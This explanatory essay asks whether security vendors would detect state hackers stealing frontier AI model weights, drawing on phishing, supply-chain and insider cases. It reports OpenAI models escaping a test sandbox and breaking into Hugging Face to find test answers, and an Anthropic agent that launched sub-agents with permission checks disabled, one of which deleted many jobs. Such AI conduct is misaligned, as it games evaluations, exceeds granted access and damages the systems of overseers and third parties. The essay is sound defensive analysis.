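Some suppliers also own part of the developer. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Because a theft could make an investor's shares less valuable, the investor has a strong reason to warn the company privately, but it might also prefer that nobody else found out.

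Microsoft now also depends on the developers for its own service. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, explains that since June 2026 OpenAI has been able to use its own infrastructure to handle some requests to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft already had a similar arrangement with Anthropic. A break-in at either developer could therefore affect Microsoft's customers, which gives Microsoft another reason to look for one.

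Security vendors have also become the developers' business partners. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model's hacking abilities had alarmed officials, and CBS News reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had met the heads of large banks to discuss the model. CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company is a founding member of the project and has evaluated the model.

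According to CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders*, the company is also part of OpenAI's comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. CrowdStrike told investors it was the only security company among the launch partners of both programmes. By September, it was building on OpenAI's technology and selling through Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout*.

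Early access to a model helps a vendor's other customers, because its analysts can study what the model might do before attackers have anything as capable. But when CrowdStrike advised OpenAI in July, it was investigating a company whose model it wanted for its products. It still had every reason to tell OpenAI what it found. It was much less certain to publish a finding that embarrassed OpenAI, although an incident responder would normally need the client's permission to publish anyway.

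Google can monitor Google DeepMind without hiring an outside vendor, but this makes its findings harder for outsiders to check. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) covers a Google Cloud report, which it dates to 12 February. In the report, Google Cloud said it had not observed direct attacks by advanced state-linked groups on frontier models or generative AI products. It had seen companies and researchers try to copy its models by distillation, which does not involve stealing the weights.

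Google sees a lot, so its statement is some evidence that such attacks were rare. But "direct attacks on frontier models" may not include an attempt to steal the password of an engineer who works on one, and nobody outside Google can search its records for attacks it missed.

### SugarGh0st and SweetSpecter

In the best-documented case, from May 2024, attackers tried to reach a frontier developer by emailing its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that the sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a compressed file called "some problems.zip". The file contained a shortcut that looked harmless but would run a script when opened.

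The script showed the employee a document listing apparent ChatGPT errors while it installed a small software library and used that to run code through Windows. It then decrypted SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan that lets someone elsewhere control the computer. The attackers could have used it to record what the employee typed, take screenshots and copy files.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described the campaign without naming the target. It found fewer than ten recipients, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint first observed the attachment on 8 May, and Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) dates its report to 16 May.

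Researchers at the network company Cisco had already described the SugarGh0st malware in November 2023. Proofpoint found that the new shortcut was almost identical to one Cisco had published, including its forged timestamps. Anyone could have copied the published file, so this was fairly weak evidence that the same people were responsible. Proofpoint also found that the domain controlling the new malware had briefly shared an internet address with a domain from the group's earlier activity, which is harder to explain by copying.

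Proofpoint provisionally named the cluster UNK_SweetSpecter. Traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns suggested Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint could not strengthen that attribution or confidently connect the campaign to a particular state objective. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research team, later cited the case as a sign that attackers were using SugarGh0st against a wider range of organisations, so the malware alone is weak evidence of who sent it.

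Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The attackers' choice of AI experts as targets and their requests to be put in touch with technical staff support this. Proofpoint also noted a Reuters report from 8 May that the US government was trying to limit Chinese access to such technology. But Proofpoint first saw the attachment that same day, so the attackers had almost certainly begun preparing before the article appeared.

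OpenAI said in October that it had been a target. It said a "credible source" had told it in May that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that its existing controls had stopped the messages before they reached the work accounts. It did not say what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts.

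The tip was still useful, even though OpenAI's controls had already blocked the work emails. A company's filters block many malicious messages, so a few more would not necessarily show that someone was targeting particular employees. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it investigated the attackers' infrastructure and found ChatGPT accounts using it too. It banned the accounts, whose users had asked about software flaws, how to scan the internet for vulnerable machines, and which attachment names would avoid blocking.

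OpenAI was almost certainly the organisation that Proofpoint left unnamed. OpenAI credits Proofpoint for the image of the phishing email, and both companies' public accounts describe the same malware and an attachment with the same name.

The source of the tip is less certain because, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, OpenAI did not identify it. Proofpoint is the obvious candidate, but in its report it thanked a Yahoo security team for working on the investigation. Yahoo provides personal email accounts, which a filter on a company's work email would not normally cover. Both companies may have contributed evidence, and either could have contacted OpenAI. The image also does not prove that OpenAI was a Proofpoint customer, since Proofpoint could have obtained the email from another recipient or from Yahoo.

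### Attacks in 2026

Proofpoint found another campaign around the AI industry in 2026, but its known targets were people who study or advise on AI. The emails began on 8 July, according to Greig (2026) in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*. A China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419 first posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee".

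The first message contained nothing malicious. If the target replied, the group sent a link that led through several addresses to a fake page for Microsoft's OneDrive storage service, where it tried to collect the target's password. This makes email filtering harder, because the first message is harmless and the target expects the second.

Despite the article's title, the targets Greig describes in this campaign worked at universities, think tanks and law firms. Proofpoint would not name them, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university centre, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). DiMolfetta's *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (2026) reports that the attackers also pretended to work for Anthropic. Anthropic might have seen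 no trace of this in its own systems, because an attacker can use an employee's name without accessing the employee's account.

CrowdStrike reported in June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of the targeted state intrusions at technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the company as saying these groups want AI capabilities they can't build fast enough themselves. That motive is plausible, but "technology companies" is a broad category, and the percentage does not show how many victims developed frontier models.

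OpenAI has described intrusions that did reach its systems, though it did not attribute them to a state. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that attackers put malware in a popular open-source package, and that the malware infected two employees' devices in May. The attackers used the employees' access to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had taken other code or reached customer data.

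The repositories also held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and required Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI had been rolling out settings that would have blocked the infected package, but the two devices did not have them yet. The company hired an incident response firm but did not name it or say who first noticed the attack.

An earlier attack reached OpenAI through another free code package, Axios. CS Finance Portal's *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices* links that attack to a North Korean group, though OpenAI mentions Axios in its post on the TanStack attack without naming a culprit. Even if the link is right, the group tampered with a package that many companies use, so it may not have targeted OpenAI specifically.

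The July incident shows more about what a developer can miss inside its own network. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The models could install software packages only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to look for the test's answers.

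Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and had already begun reconstructing the attack when OpenAI's staff contacted it. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity. But in a letter, US Rep. Casar's office says the companies' disclosures suggest the intrusion took place several days before OpenAI knew about it.

The models should have stayed in one place, but they crossed a frontier developer's research network and attacked another company. They were looking for test answers, not model weights, and no foreign government was involved. According to the published accounts, the two companies' own teams noticed the activity, and CrowdStrike, the only security vendor OpenAI names, helped with the response.

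Some spying would leave no trace in a vendor's records. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation that covered a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which EDR software on a laptop would not detect. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

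Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to apply. In the sentence Constantin quotes, Anthropic doesn't say who they were or whether it hired any. If they resemble the North Korean workers that CrowdStrike tracked, a vendor with records from other employers might recognise one after the company laptop arrived, but Anthropic would have to catch the others at the interview.

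### When the developer sees the victims

AI developers can also discover attacks on others. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called a highly sophisticated espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Firstpost's *China launched ‘highly sophisticated’ AI-led espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used Claude to help attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic said it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

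Anthropic was in much the same position as a platform operator. The attackers' instructions to Claude all went through Anthropic, whereas the thirty organisations might have used thirty different security vendors, none with enough records to connect the attacks. If a spy asks a model to help choose or research targets, the model's developer may learn who the targets are before the first malicious message arrives.

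The developer sees less of what happens next. A model's output may describe a server break-in that never happened, and the developer can't check the server's logs, so it is hard to tell an organisation whether the attackers got in or only tried. Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whether it warned all thirty organisations or only those where the group had some success. No developer can see what a spy does with a freely available model run on private machines.

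A group that spreads its work across several companies' models is harder to recognise, because each developer sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that AI companies' findings are especially valuable when shared with hosting companies, software makers and social media platforms. It also says OpenAI's investigations benefit from its peers' work.

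American agencies want this exchange to go further. In a joint advisory on Chinese companies' use of distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommended that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare suspicious activity. They were concerned about companies that split their requests among providers to avoid detection, but a spy can just as easily open accounts at several developers. In 2024 OpenAI could search its own records for the infrastructure behind the SweetSpecter emails, but it would have had to ask Anthropic and Google whether the group was also using Claude or Gemini.

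## Would those vendors see a campaign to steal model weights?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. The reviews used a scale from the research organisation RAND that rates how well a company protects its model weights. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of 5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

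Each level corresponds to the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same states, when the target is a top priority |

The scale covers both physical and digital routes to the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, not their models, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a stolen model would be.

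Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders could get details wrong, and they might overlook weaknesses as easily as strengths. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its February 2026 risk report, where it listed attackers that its protections for model weights were not meant to stop, including state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

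The August edition of Anthropic's risk report kept state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Anthropic knows its own systems far better than its competitors', so its statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Anthropic also thinks the industry should do better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's recommendations for other developers mention RAND's security level 4.

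If a developer can't reliably keep a state's hackers out, it matters more that somebody notices them quickly. A late warning is also less useful when model weights are stolen than in most break-ins, because a company can cancel a stolen password months after the theft but can't cancel a copy of a model.

### From the first email to the weight store

A campaign will often start outside the developer's network, with attempts to reach its employees. An email filter or an employee's personal email provider may have a record of these attempts. Other customers' data helps most at this stage, because hackers interested in AI also write to professors, policy advisers and suppliers, often from the same servers and with similar stories. The vendor may recognise the sender even if the developer isn't its customer, and can tip the developer off, as somebody did for OpenAI in the SweetSpecter case.

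A vendor's warning doesn't always reach the target's employer. If Google sees a state-backed group trying to phish an engineer's personal Gmail account, it warns the engineer. The employer finds out only if the engineer mentions it or Google contacts the company separately.

The next traces appear when the attacker gets in. A sign-in provider may record a login from an unfamiliar address, and an EDR vendor may record a new program on a laptop. Either vendor can check whether the same address or program has turned up elsewhere. This check can work within minutes, and it works well if the attacker has used the address or program before.

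Anthropic's controls affect which traces an intruder would leave. Only approved devices can sign in to systems containing weights, and those systems block sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Someone who stole an engineer's credentials and tried them from abroad should therefore fail, and the failed attempt may leave a useful record. To succeed, the intruder would probably have to work through a machine inside Anthropic, which helps the defenders much more if that machine is a laptop running EDR than if it is a network appliance that can't run it.

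Once inside, an intruder has to get from an ordinary machine to the systems that hold the weights. EDR may record the movement between laptops and servers, and the cloud provider normally records changes to accounts and permissions. Other customers' data still has some value here, since a vendor may have learned from it the order in which a certain group usually takes these steps. But administrators change permissions often, and every company arranges them differently, so a change that would be alarming at one developer may be routine at another.

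Vendors may have little time to connect intrusions at different customers. In its coverage of a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026, CyberScoop described an intrusion that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A vendor whose analysts need a day to compare customers would be too late to prevent such a takeover.

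Records from other customers are of little use once the intruder reaches the weight files. Legitimate programs also read those files, such as when a server loads the model. Whether a read is suspicious depends on which jobs the developer was running, who had approved them and where the data went. A cloud provider may hold the access log, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare, and their systems differ. So the developer has to work out for itself what is normal, as the State Department did with its mailboxes before the 2023 intrusion.

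Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. This can block an intruder who has taken over one account, and it lets the approver ask why a colleague needs the files. A security vendor would be less able to question the request because it wouldn't know what the colleague was working on.

The developer's own monitoring can fail too. In an incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this because the jobs had disappeared. No spy was involved, and Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake. But if somebody had used such an agent to copy files, no jobs would have disappeared, and Anthropic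 would have had to rely on its other controls, including those on outgoing data.

### How long the copying takes

In May 2025 Anthropic said the protections it was introducing for more capable models included limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so such limits make copying them take longer and give defenders more time to notice.

The time is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a speed many offices have, the transfer takes

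16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes a hundred times as long, or 18.5 days. Both are far shorter than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage.

That median also gives a rough idea of how likely an intruder is to be discovered during the transfer. Suppose that the chance of discovery is the same every day and that half of all intruders are found by day 122. The chance of discovery within t days is then

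1 − 2^(−t / 122)

| Speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of discovery in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 0.1% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 1% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 10% |
| 1.5 megabits a second | 123 days | 50% |

The last column is probably too optimistic about ordinary detection, because Mandiant's median leaves out intruders whom nobody has found. But the column also assumes that nobody is watching the transfer. At 10 megabits a second, about 108 gigabytes leave every day. A cloud provider might never notice that amount among its customers' traffic. A developer could set an alarm for a tiny fraction of that amount if it knows that its weight store should send nothing to unfamiliar addresses.

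The limit on outbound data also makes vendors' warnings more useful. If a vendor connects the traces a day after the copying starts, a developer without a limit has already lost the model. A developer that lets out only 10 megabits a second has lost about 5% of the data and has more than two weeks left to stop the rest, so even Google's delayed warnings might arrive in time.

Developers can't slow down every connection. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so copies of the weights presumably have to travel between companies. Those transfers need fast connections, which the developer has to watch especially closely because large transfers are normal on them.

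A limit also doesn't protect small secrets. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) connects the Financial Times report with the two companies' recent discoveries about breaking encryption. A written account of such a discovery might take up 5 megabytes, which a thief could copy out in four seconds at 10 megabits a second. The same is true of notes on how to train a model, and a state that couldn't get the weights might settle for those.

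### Multiplying the chances

Four steps must succeed in sequence for a vendor to recognise an attacker and warn the developer before the weights are stolen. The table compares two routes. All its values are assumptions chosen to show how the chances combine, not estimates from real cases.

| Step | Through staff laptops | Through unmonitored appliances |
|---|---|---|
| The path crosses a sensor | 0.9 | 0.2 |
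| Someone keeps the record | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The activity resembles a known actor | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The vendor warns in time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four | 14% | 0.8% |

The appliances have no sensors of their own, but the first value in that column isn't zero because a neighbouring server or a firewall may record something. Each value is the chance of success if all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is why multiplying them is legitimate:

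0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008

The first route is 18 times as likely to produce a warning as the second, although no single value differs by more than a factor of 4.5. Because the values are multiplied, even a vendor that is fairly good at every step will often fail to produce a warning. If four steps each work 80% of the time, all four work only 41% of the time.

The 14% is only the chance that a vendor uses what it knows about an attacker to warn the developer in time. The theft could also be stopped without such a warning, since EDR may block a malicious program without knowing who sent it, or the developer's own staff may spot something strange. But for the appliance route, these other chances of detection are probably low too, because the developer's staff also have few records to examine.

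### Insiders and compromised suppliers

Vendors can help most in the early stages of a campaign, which an insider can skip. An employee who works on the weights sends no phishing email and signs in from an approved laptop. If a foreign government has bribed or threatened that employee, there may be no trace at any other company. North Korean IT workers are a partial exception, since they leave similar traces at many employers, but a government that wanted weights could recruit someone with a real identity and career.

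Anthropic counts anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. That could be a large group. Even if no vendor recognises an insider, requiring a second approval makes it harder for that person to act alone, and limits on outgoing data apply to employees too.

Suppliers have insiders as well. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors used the key to access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks but did not get the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that it responded much faster than it detected the problem. The case also shows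 that outside tips can be valuable, although The Next Web doesn't identify who sent this one.

AI agents are becoming another kind of insider, one that may work with an employee's permissions but much faster and with less supervision. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models. An EDR vendor may have trouble telling a harmful agent from a legitimate one, because an agent that runs hundreds of commands in an hour can look like an intruder even when it is doing its job.

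A compromised vendor is a more serious problem, since attackers may get in through the same company that holds the evidence of the theft. A cloud provider runs the machines that hold the weights and keeps the logs of who used them. An intruder who controlled the provider's systems might be able to copy the weights and alter the logs. EDR software also has extensive access to the laptops it protects, so an attacker who took over its maker could learn what the developer can detect.

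The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than its computing providers. It treats an earlier version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as a promise to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host the weights, and expresses doubt that Anthropic could do this. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the essay. Under the definition in the February report, a provider's engineers who can access the machines could count as sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic does not aim to stop.

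The essay's general argument is mostly right. A developer can encrypt the stored files and keep the key, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some hardware can hide data in use from the machine's owner, so the developer doesn't have to trust the owner as much, but it then has to trust the hardware's maker. When Storm-0558 stole Microsoft's signing key, customers had no record of the theft, and a developer could be in the same position if someone broke into its cloud provider.

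Anthropic expects this problem to grow. In the August report, it said that new computing power is coming from providers whose security is at different stages of development. Each additional provider gives attackers another place to steal the weights.

### Why a vendor might catch it

State hacking groups reuse software because writing it takes time, and the people who attack an AI developer this year may have attacked a telecommunications company last year. The Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups that vendors follow have kept recognisable habits for years, despite frequent publicity.

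A recent case suggests that even operations against very well-defended targets can share tools with other campaigns. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) described attacks on several US government agencies, including on sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. American officials told The New York Times that the attackers used ARTEX, the AI hacking tool that Storm-0940 used in October. If the reports are right, a defender who had studied the ConnectWise campaign would have had some idea what to look for.

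A state would also probably need more than one attempt. Suppose the attacker tries the laptop route five times. If the attempts were independent, a 14% chance each time would give a 54% chance of at least one timely warning. They aren't independent, because a vendor that doesn't know this attacker will fail to recognise it every time. If the 0.5 for recognising the actor applies once to the whole campaign and the other chances apply afresh to each attempt, the result is

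0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^5) ≈ 41%

That is still nearly three times the chance for a single attempt. This figure assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failure. But it also assumes that a warning about one attempt doesn't help the vendor with the next, though such a warning often would.

Attempts to get in through suppliers leave more traces for vendors to find. An attacker who can't get into the developer may try a software company, a contractor or a data centre, and those organisations have security vendors of their own. If the attacker tampers with a widely used program, any of its users could notice, and a customer that has nothing to do with AI may be the first to report the problem.

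### Why every vendor might miss it

Vendors are more likely to catch careless campaigns. A state can take more care when the weights are a top priority, which is the difference between levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale. It can buy new servers, write new software and give the work to people whose habits no vendor has recorded. BRICKSTORM's operators avoided reusing files even though they targeted several kinds of company, and a group with only one target would have even less reason to reuse anything.

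AI is making such care easier. CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's September report described an operation that used AI to examine the firmware of network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Not all of them will have worked, but an attacker with a supply of new flaws can use a different one on each victim, so there may be no second victim of the same flaw whose records could help a vendor.

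Known tools may also become less useful as evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that the largely automated method used in a suspected state campaign in 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of that method. If state spies and lone individuals use the same agents, a vendor may detect a spy's attack and treat it as routine crime. This also weakens the ARTEX example, because anyone could download ARTEX and the agencies were breached even though attackers had already used it elsewhere.

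Warnings about the early stages of a campaign may not help with the later ones. Suppose a vendor recognises a state's phishing emails in March and warns the developer, which blocks the emails and closes the case. In May the same state gets in through an appliance with no sensor. The earlier warning would help only if it led the developer to search the rest of its network, and that search would need records from the appliance.

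Demand for stolen weights may also grow. In August Anthropic predicted that theft would become more attractive as developers block easier ways to get a model's abilities, such as using false customer accounts or training another model on its answers. Without those options, a state has more reason to spend money on a careful break-in.

Vendors would probably see parts of a broad campaign against a developer, particularly the attackers' emails and their attacks on suppliers. There is much less reason to expect vendors to see a single careful intrusion reach the weights.

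### What would improve the odds

The invented calculation suggests where extra effort would be most useful. The rows below add one improvement at a time to the appliance route, again with assumed values:

| Change | Assumed effect | Chance of a timely warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% |
| Sensors on or beside most appliances | 0.2 becomes 0.8 | 3.2% |
| Longer logs | 0.5 becomes 0.9 | 5.8% |
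| An agreed way to warn | 0.4 becomes 0.8 | 11.5% |
| Wider searches across customers | 0.2 becomes 0.3 | 17.3% |

All four improvements together would raise the chance of a timely warning by a factor of more than 20, but the vendor would still fail to warn in time in about five cases out of six. The improvements also depend on each other, since longer logs help little if no sensor is supplying data, and even a perfect warning channel doesn't help if the vendor hasn't seen the campaign.

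The neglected systems include appliances, the software that manages virtual servers, and the clusters where models train. On machines where EDR can't run or would slow the work too much, the developer can still collect logs and monitor network traffic. It can also place a decoy file, which no legitimate program has reason to open, beside the real weights. An alarm on the decoy can detect an intruder whom no vendor recognises, but an intruder who knows exactly which file to take may never touch it.

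Keeping logs for longer need not be expensive if the developer is selective. Records of who opened the weight files, who approved the access and how much data left the developer's systems are small compared with everything that EDR collects. Two or three years of these records would cover an intrusion as long as the average BRICKSTORM case. They should be stored where the developer's ordinary administrators can't delete them, and preferably not only with the cloud provider that holds the weights.

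Anthropic has made a similar case for keeping customers' requests to its most capable models for 30 days. It said it caught several attacks made through compromised customer accounts only by examining many requests over time. Some customers may object because they chose Anthropic's service partly because it kept nothing. A 30-day record is far better than none, though most espionage lasts much longer.

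An agreed warning channel would take little effort to set up. Each developer could give the main vendors, including those it doesn't buy from, a contact who answers at any hour and a way for each side to verify the other's identity. The channel should not depend on the developer's own email. Agreeing in advance that a vendor can call on suspicion alone would also help. Vendors want strong evidence before they name a state, but the developer needs only enough evidence to justify checking its outgoing traffic that evening.

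Employees also need a channel for reporting state-attack warnings they receive on personal accounts. A developer could ask staff for these reports and promise that nobody will get into trouble for them. Google's and Apple's private warnings would then reach the people who could connect them with something odd at work.

Permission to search across customers is harder to get, because some of the companies that would do the searching compete with the developer. One compromise is to let the vendor's software check the developer's records against traces from other victims and show analysts only the records that match. The developer would keep most of its activity private but would still find out if an address from a break-in at a supplier had also contacted its own network. Developers could make the same arrangement with each other, which would partly make up for their small number.

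These measures would help somebody notice an intruder, but they wouldn't by themselves take a developer to level 4. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. All of this could slow the development of models, and a company that did it alone might fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for requiring it of everyone. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

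Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified assessments of the threats they face. An intelligence agency might learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service was planning to steal a model, before anyone had sent an email or touched a machine that a vendor could watch. Once warned, the developer would know to search its appliances and tighten limits on outgoing data, even if no vendor had detected the attacker.
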